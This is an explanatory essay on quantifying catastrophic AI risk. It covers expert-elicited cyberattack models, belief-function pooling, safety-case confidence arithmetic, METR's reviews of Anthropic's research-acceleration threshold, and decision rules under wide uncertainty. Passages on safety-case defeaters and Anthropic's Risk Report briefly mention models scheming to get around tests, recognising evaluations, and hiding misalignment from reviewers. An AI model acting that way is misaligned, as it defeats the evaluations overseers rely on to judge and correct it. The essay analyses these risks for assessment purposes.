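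The result also depends on which steps the model includes. The model covers only one route to catastrophe and, as Bates points out, assumes only one advanced AI is ever built. If ten systems each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

### Modelling attacks by people who use AI

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. They work mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that has since built models of cyberattacks by people using AI. Its general method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, starts from the harm expected without AI and then estimates how much AI adds. For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

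yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split each attack into tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. For one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks. The experts gave a most likely value, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

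A computer turned the answers into distributions and sampled from them many times. Each sample used only one expert's answers, to avoid mixing incompatible views. The combined distribution therefore includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

Breaking the harm into factors narrows the estimate only if people know the factors much better than they know the total. Suppose an analyst's uncertainty about each of the four factors is lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, so that the 95th percentile is about five times the 5th. If the errors are independent, the product has a log standard deviation of 1.0, and its 95th percentile is about 27 times its 5th. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the ratio is about 720.

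In almost all of the nine models, the range of yearly harm widened as the assumed AI became more capable. For the ransomware model, the human experts' distributions also had longer upper tails at higher capability. The experts were extrapolating to systems nobody had yet observed, and they disagreed about what solving hard benchmark tasks would mean for real attacks.

For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different professional personas. In the ransomware model, where the team could compare them with human experts, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less and did not become consistently more uncertain as the assumed AI improved. Their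 narrower range of estimates is weak evidence of greater knowledge, since five personas of one AI model may make the same mistakes.

It also seems to have distorted some of the results. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. One reason was that the simulated experts thought current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Another was that they sometimes replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is:

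mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 100 and the range is 50 to 1,000, the mean is about 242. If somebody cuts the top of the range to 200, the mean falls to about 108, although the most likely number is still 100. Narrowing the range without justification can therefore make the danger look smaller.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They leave out improvements in defence and entirely new kinds of attack, and they think experts probably estimate extreme damage poorly when asked only for an average and a range. The method's advantage is that some of its predictions can be checked. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks and damage does not rise, its makers can look for the faulty estimate.

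### Wide bands and unlisted harms

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use coarser estimates. Their framework borrows from nuclear and aerospace engineering, but they warn that a modern AI system, unlike a power system, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each might lead to harm, and record their assumptions. They then choose likelihood and severity bands, which may each cover a factor of ten or more, and leave a margin for dangers they have not foreseen.

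The framework estimates likelihood by multiplying the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If each is between 1% and 10%, the product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. This wide range accurately reflects how little the assessors know, but a regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could not tell from it whether the system passes.

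Wide uncertainty bands and careful records don't help with a harm missing from the list of risks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main problem, and divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's probability and cost.

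One proposal is based on a US government exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind, and the quantity of radioactive caesium. An AI version might describe how a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

The underwriters' simplest model multiplies the yearly frequency of each type of catastrophe by its average cost, then adds the results to get the expected yearly loss. A newly imagined event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $100 billion adds $10 million to that total. Each round of speculation should move some of the risk from the unknown part of the total to the estimated part. The total could also fall if the underwriters find that a frightening scenario is very unlikely.

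Each added detail makes a scenario less probable but often more convincing. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, may help with this. But no number of rounds can show how many dangers a team has missed, and the team may run out of ideas before it has found them all.

### When two experts conflict

Lohn proposes changing what analysts ask experts. An expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence of safety behind the other 80%, or might know almost nothing about it. Lohn therefore divides an expert's view into support for catastrophe, support against it, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. Belief is the support for catastrophe, and Plausibility is that support plus the ignorance.

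This allows people with very different probabilities to agree about part of the evidence. In Lohn's example, a skeptic assigns 0.05% to the case for catastrophe, 49.95% to the case against it and 50% to ignorance, while a concerned person assigns 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. If the probability of catastrophe is the support for it divided by the total support for and against, the skeptic's is 0.1% and the concerned person's is 25%, as in the adversarial collaboration. On this reading, the two agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked the participants the questions that would show whether this reading is right.

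The method becomes more controversial when analysts combine experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, and another is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety. Neither admits any ignorance. Multiplying their views gives:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both support safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

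Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so both Belief and Plausibility are 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. The table also includes other ways to combine the two experts' estimates.

| Assumption | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| No ignorance, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
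| Each expert is only 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are all ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| No ignorance, but both experts have read the same evidence | 17% | 17% |

(The last row uses logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.)

Dempster's rule combines the two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. It treats the experts as independent sources and, in this case, gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if everyone starts at 50%, an assumption that nobody stated. Both estimates are below 50%, so both count as evidence of safety. If everyone instead started at 1%, the same estimates would both count as evidence of danger, and Bayes' rule would combine them to about 81%.

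The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example of how Dempster's rule can go wrong. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. The rule discards all the conflict and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of 100%, which is safer but hardly informative. Much of the trouble comes from each doctor ruling out the other's diagnosis. If each shifted 0.1 percentage points from their own diagnosis to the other's, Dempster's rule would put the tumour at about 5%.

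Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on probability and causation, criticized belief functions more broadly in 1990. He argued that the methods for updating and combining them can produce results that are no basis for rational decisions, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods often do better. Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied answers, and values the approach mainly for making people explain what they do not know.

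Lohn's questions are useful even without the rules for combining answers. Publishing each expert's judgment of how strong the evidence is on each side would show whether the experts disagree or lack information. The combined range shows this less clearly, because much of its width can come from the analyst's choice of rule.

### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers can count past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider comparisons with other species or technologies too loose. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid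 strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, which they consider little better than a guess.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record is enough reason to trust such judgements, because ordinary questions barely test a person's skill with tiny probabilities. Suppose each of 100 unrelated disasters has a 0.1% chance of happening. One forecaster gives each a 0.1% chance, and another gives each 1%. There is a 90% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the record favours the first forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 such questions, all without a disaster. The tournament's results support this doubt, since accuracy on its short-term questions was unrelated to views about extinction.

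Forecasters reply that policymakers will make assumptions about these risks whether or not anyone writes them down. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, argues that disagreements are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. If one official calls a catastrophe "unlikely" and another calls it "a real possibility", they may both mean 5%, or their estimates may differ by a factor of 100. The forecasters don't claim great precision, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled people have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

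The evidence supports using these estimates to locate disagreements, but not treating a group's median as a measured accident rate. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. At the concerned group's original estimate of 25%, it removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, and at the skeptics' 0.1%, it removes 0.01 percentage points. Both groups should support the measure if its cost is low enough and reject it if its cost is too high. Between those two cost limits, which differ by a factor of 250, the decision depends on whose estimate the government adopts, and neither the debates nor the models have shown which is right.

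## How AI safety cases and company safety policies handle wide ranges

A company has to decide whether to release an AI model even if experts still disagree about the danger. Developers increasingly set out their reasons in a safety case, a format that the British nuclear industry adopted in 1965. The main claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, such as "the system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks." The evidence only makes that statement more or less probable, so whoever approves the release also needs to know how confident to be in it.

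### A short safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example about AI-assisted hacking. Part of it concerns new types of attack, which nobody can test for in advance because nobody knows what they will be. The developer argues instead that it would notice such an attack and withdraw the model in time. In simplified form:

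- Main claim: the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.
- Sub-claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five more, and the developer will switch the model off within a day of that.
- Evidence for the last sub-claim: the developer tested its emergency shutdown, and it worked.
- Defeater: managers under pressure might not follow the procedure in a real emergency.

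The time limits add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so Barrett and colleagues list that condition as a separate side-claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim itself, the quality of the evidence, or whether the evidence supports the claim. The defeater about managers is of the third kind, because even a flawless shutdown test may be weak evidence of what people would do when a shutdown costs money.

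The example also shows that some doubts are hard to quantify. If monitoring might miss an attack, someone has to estimate how much harm that attack could do. But the developer relied on monitoring because nobody could describe the attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm of any kind.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a main claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and an assessor has 2% doubt about each. The chance that at least one is false cannot be more than the sum of the doubts:

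doubt in the main claim ≤ 10 × 2% = 20%

An assessor who is 98% confident in each of ten sub-claims may be anywhere from 80% to 98% confident that all ten are true. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as low as 2% if a single mistake would undermine all ten. It is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if the sub-claims are independent, and 20% if no two can be wrong together.

Barrett and colleagues' illustrative numbers for the hacking example give 48% confidence in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in shutdown. Multiplying these gives 22%. Adding up the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) gives 115%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence. They calculate that the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, counting the side-claims, to reach 95% for the main claim. By the same arithmetic, a full safety case with 70 components would need about 99.93% in each.

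This arithmetic penalises thorough work. A developer who splits one vague claim into five precise ones, and admits a little doubt about each, will report less confidence than a competitor who leaves the claim vague. The lower figure is usually the better estimate, because the vague claim depended on the same five things, but a reader comparing the two cases could easily conclude that the careful developer had the more dangerous system.

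Developers can avoid an overconfident yes or no by including a probability in the claim. For example, a developer could argue that the chance of cyberattacks causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%, rather than that there is no unacceptable risk. The same evidence supports this weaker claim with more confidence, and a regulator can see what level of risk the developer considers acceptable.

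### Where the confidence figures come from

Someone still has to supply a number for each part. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and estimate again. Barrett and colleagues ran it for up to five rounds, using the AI model GPT-4o-mini to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles.

The team first tested the simulated panel on 100 forecasting questions that were settled after the model's training data ended. By the team's measure, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The team then used the panel to estimate the chance of each of eight possible defeaters holding against a published template for this kind of safety case. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including the one for the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. The estimate for the eighth,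 that models scheme to get around the tests, was 19%. When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

As with the simulated experts in the cyberattack models, that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Forecasters can also be well calibrated while knowing little about the individual questions. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus, and a forecaster who knew only that 40% of such questions end in "yes" could answer 40% every time and be perfectly calibrated.

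Taken literally, and assuming the eight defeaters are independent, the figures would also imply only about a 1 in 3,700 chance that none of them holds. Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of the defeaters. They use the numbers mainly to decide which to tackle first, a decision that also depends on how much each would damage the argument and how much effort it would take to resolve. They conclude that numerical confidence is hard to establish but that trying to do so improves the safety case.

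Many practitioners are more sceptical. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 people had a negative view of quantifying confidence in safety cases and only one had a positive view.

### How the parts support the whole

Barrett and colleagues took their formulas from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in software safety. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending those formulas for general use. They had found that the results were always very low and hardly depended on the argument.

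The first step in their new method is to determine why a claim has several sub-claims. The table uses their example of three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| All are needed, and each is more likely if the earlier ones hold | 76% |
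| Each covers a different third of the possible situations | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can yield anything from 55% to 99.7%, and picking the wrong row will distort the result more than misjudging a sub-claim by a few points. The hacking example belongs in one of the rows where every sub-claim must hold, since a shutdown procedure is useless if nobody notices the attack. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and again got 22%.

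The last row describes arguments that reach one conclusion in several ways. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page safety argument published in August, uses four arguments to conclude that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on alignment tests, each make it "unlikely". The other two, based on deliberately adversarial training experiments and on the training process, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

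Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four arguments remove doubts independently, the remaining doubt is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.3%. If they all remove the same doubts, it is 15%. The true figure is probably between 0.3% and 15%, because a model that could hide its misalignment might mislead both the tests and the people drawing lessons from its predecessors. Reviewers should spend at least as much time on how the four arguments might fail together as on each one separately.

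Bloomfield and Rushby's own treatment of shared failures can be too harsh. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the two methods are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by a 90% confidence that the methods really are independent, which leaves 89.5%, less than testing provides alone. If the methods turn out to overlap completely, the assessor should fall back to 95%, not to zero, and the combined confidence is then:

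0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%

Averaging confidence across sub-claims causes a different problem. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 earlier methods for quantifying confidence and found that every one could produce implausible results. If a case has two equally weighted sub-claims, one at 95% and one at 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten sub-claims at 95% each, the average rises to 91% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the weights should reflect the real risks, and that reviewers should reject an argument with a sub-claim as doubtful as the 50% one before anyone calculates. This is reasonable, but reviewers must still decide how much confidence a sub-claim needs before they treat it as true.

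Bloomfield and Rushby also use confidence in an argument to calculate risk, with a formula of the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a safety case that estimates the yearly risk at 1 in a million, and thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if the case were wrong. The overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% would cut the overall risk by a factor of five, while lowering the safety case's estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would make almost no difference.

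### Assuming the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference is a stricter way to combine test results with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, but an assessor can rarely justify every detail of one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the assessor can instead state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then takes the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

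Suppose that, based on how engineers built a system, an assessor is 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 runs. The assessor has no view about how the other 10% is spread, and wants to know whether the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts all of the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and all of the 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because failure-free runs then do the least to tell the two apart. After n runs without failure, the confidence is:

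0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 92% after 300 clean runs, 95% after about 830 and 99.3% after 3,000. The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior beliefs, needs about 3,000 clean runs to reach 95%. But an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3,270 to reach 95%. Most of the saving in runs therefore comes from the initial belief, and the result is cautious only to the extent that this belief is well founded.

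The worst prior also depends on the question, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that borrowing one from a different question makes the result too optimistic. In the example, reusing the prior above to estimate the expected failure rate after 300 clean runs gives 1.7 in 10,000. The worst case is about 2.3 in 10,000, which comes from placing the 10% at a failure rate near 1 in 280.

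Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the approach to cover doubt about whether test runs are independent, and found conditions under which that doubt matters little. Other researchers have adapted the approach to products that keep changing. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), one extension lets the makers of self-driving cars count safe driving from before a software update if they can argue that the update was an improvement. An AI developer could use the same reasoning for a new model, but only with good evidence that it is at least as safe as the previous one, because a more capable model may be less safe.

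### Safe by design, or no problems found

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety assurance researchers at the University of York, object to the content of AI safety cases more than to the arithmetic. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they say that such cases mostly treat a model as safe to release because its developer tested it and found no serious problems. Aircraft makers also run tests, but passing them would not be enough for an engine to be accepted. The makers also rely on engineering decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm.

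They want safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. To address the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, a developer might change the training data, add safeguards at release and monitor the model afterwards, with evidence for each stage. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a rubber stamp for a decision people have already made.

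British safety law also offers developers a standard for how far to reduce risk. They must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer can sometimes apply this standard without knowing the total risk, because a cheap measure that clearly helps is worth taking whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The standard gives less guidance about an expensive measure, because whether it is worth taking depends on where in the range the risk lies. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, which would make almost any cost look proportionate.

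Design evidence is harder to get for AI than for engines. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company using another firm's model may not control when the model changes. Evidence from development can still help when models recognise tests. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, a reviewer can check that without relying on the model to behave honestly.

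### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model. The company said it could not clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, although it had been able to do so for previous models. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 was that dangerous.

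OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In both cases, the company responded to wide uncertainty by releasing the product with more safeguards, which cost money and wrongly blocked some requests.

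The safeguards then need a safety case of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that the gap made its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. Calculating how often the filters catch dangerous requests would not have revealed this problem, because the problem was that the filters were not running.

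The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they judge whether a model is within that limit. The margin should allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for people getting around the safeguards. The code also mentions how accurate similar assessments have been, which is a question of calibration.

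The code does not specify how large the margin should be, so two companies could both follow it with very different margins. A company could base its margin on its own range, as engineers do when they design a nuclear plant for the 84th percentile of shaking.

### A speed-up close to the limit

Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in July 2026, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from something else, such as more computing power.

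Evidence about this kind of risk had been getting harder to interpret all year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), two of the reasons were that the argument drew on surveys of a kind that tends to produce badly calibrated answers, and that it left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Adding that possibility to the argument is an example of model expansion.

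In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and partly on mistakes it had seen the model make.

In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

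In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it judged that the August report had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate but hid that the range extended well past the threshold.

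METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration in October. It put the speed-up at about 2x, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If that is a 90% range and the distribution is lognormal, there is about a 48% chance that the true speed-up is above 2x.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, a securities filing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 6 November, after reading METR's report, Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy accepts either observation or expectation, Anthropic could act without settling whether the measured figure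 was 1.9 or 2.1.

### Two burdens of proof

A safety policy has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A "show danger" rule requires safeguards once someone has shown that a model's risk is over the limit, while a "show safety" rule requires them unless someone has shown that the risk is under the limit. The two rules usually give the same result when the range of estimated risk is narrow, but they differ more often as it widens.

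The table shows both applied to a limit of a twofold speed-up, with a 95% confidence requirement and an assumed lognormal distribution. The range in the middle row is about as wide as METR's.

| Spread s | Ratio of 95th to 5th fractile | "Show danger": safeguards start when the median passes | "Show safety": safeguards start when the median passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
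| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

With a spread of 0.25, the "show danger" rule would let a company wait to add safeguards until its best estimate was that AI sped up research threefold. With a spread of 0.5, the "show safety" rule would require safeguards even if the best estimate was that AI slowed research down. The "show safety" rule would then apply to practically every model and no longer help distinguish dangerous ones.

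"Show safety" makes more sense when mistakes are irreversible and the safeguards have few downsides, and "show danger" when the safeguards would block many useful things and people could correct a mistake quickly. A policy can use both, for example by requiring better security and monitoring when a company cannot rule out a danger, and stopping a release when the danger is more likely than not. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2025 resemble the milder part of this approach. A combined policy avoids treating every wide range like the worst case, but the milder response may be inadequate if the model turns out to be at the dangerous end of the range.

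Each rule also gives developers a reason to distort the evidence. Under "show danger", a company benefits from weak tests, because a wide range delays its obligations. Under "show safety", it benefits from publishing a narrow range, even if its evidence doesn't justify one. Investors and customers may also push companies towards narrow ranges, since "less than two" sounds more reassuring than "between 1.3 and 3".

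Candour can also be rewarded. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it did not have to. But a company cannot count on that reaction, and a policy that depends on it will help less at the companies that need such a policy more.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to break each safety case, because the people who write it want it to succeed. The outsiders need both access and the freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it discloses that Anthropic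 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but cannot judge for themselves how wide the range should be.

A company could publish its ranges without revealing how its models work. If it recorded each range before the next assessment, outsiders could count how often the new estimate fell inside the old range. A company whose ranges were repeatedly too narrow would have to leave a larger safety margin, which would reduce the benefit of understating uncertainty.

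### What a safety case should state

A safety case should give the range for the quantity that matters to the decision, the probability attached to it, and the company's limit for that quantity. For research acceleration, the main line might read: "Our best estimate is a speed-up of 2, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3, and our limit is 2." An executive who reads only that line will know that the company cannot claim to be safely under the limit.

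The assessment should next list the two or three things that widen the range most. For example, METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so one large source of uncertainty is how well the estimate indicates overall progress. Showing how the range changes under different answers would let the company see which research is worth funding. Reporting the assessor's confidence before and after each major test would also help. If a test raised it only from 94% to 95%, most of that confidence did not come from the test.

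The safety case should then list every defeater that remains open, who accepted it and why. Bloomfield and Rushby advise counting minor doubts as well as rating them, since ten unresolved warnings from an automated check may be tolerable when a hundred are not. The limitations section of Anthropic's August report includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Such an entry is more useful if it also gives the effect on the main claim, such as how far the upper bound on the failure rate would rise if the models recognised most of the tests.

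Finally, the developer should commit in advance to reopening the case after certain events, such as a new version of the model, near-saturation of a test suite, an incident that contradicts a sub-claim, or the discovery that a safeguard was switched off. Any numerical trigger should be set below the limit by a margin that depends on the range. If the limit were 2 and the range were METR's, a developer that wanted to be 95% confident of staying under the limit would have to reopen the case when its best estimate reached about 1.3.

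## Decision rules for ranges that stay wide

Suppose a developer has finished the safety case for a new AI model and still puts p, the chance that a full release would cause a catastrophe, anywhere between 0.01% and 5%. A full release would bring benefits worth 10, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. A restricted release, to fewer users and with more safeguards, would bring benefits worth 7 and be a fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe. Delay brings nothing and risks nothing. The expected payoffs depend on p:

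| Option | Formula | p = 0.01% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.5% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 − 1,000p | 9.9 | 8 | 5 | −40 |
| Restricted release | 7 − 200p | 6.98 | 6.6 | 6 | −3 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best if p is below 0.375%, restricted release if p is between 0.375% and 3.5%, and delay if p is higher. The developer's range includes values in all three regions, so the range alone doesn't settle the choice. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these can lead the same developer to different decisions.

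### Averaging over the range

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, averaged over all the possibilities. Each payoff here is linear in p, so only the mean of p affects the choice. With a mean of 0.2%, the developer releases the model fully, and with 0.5%, it restricts the release.

If the distribution is lognormal with a median of 0.12%, widening the spread from 1 to 1.7 raises the mean from 0.2% to about 0.5% and changes the decision.

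The case for this rule rests largely on theorems about consistency. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and the payoffs in the example are already in units of utility. The philosopher John Broome recommends the rule for climate policy even though firm probabilities are lacking: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded" (quoted in Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, *Climate Change Assessments*).

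The main objection is that someone has to choose the mean, and thin evidence may not justify any particular choice. The mean is 2.5% if the developer treats every value between 0.01% and 5% as equally likely, but 0.8% if it treats them as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Both favour restricted release, but an expert whose best guess is 0.2% would favour full release, and nothing in the range justifies preferring one of these figures. Bradley and colleagues write that policymakers may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on guesses they made only because the rule requires a number.

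### Judging each option by its worst case

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets that many people rank in a way no single probability can explain. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a version with two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while urn B has black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. If they were using a single probability, they would have to think that black and red each had less than a 50% chance in urn B, which is impossible because the chances add up to 100%.

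Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by supposing that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. In the worst case, a bet on either colour from urn B has no chance of winning, while a bet on urn A still has a 50% chance. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. In the release example, the lowest payoffs are −40 for full release, −3 for restricted release and 0 for delay, so a developer who follows the worst-case rule delays.

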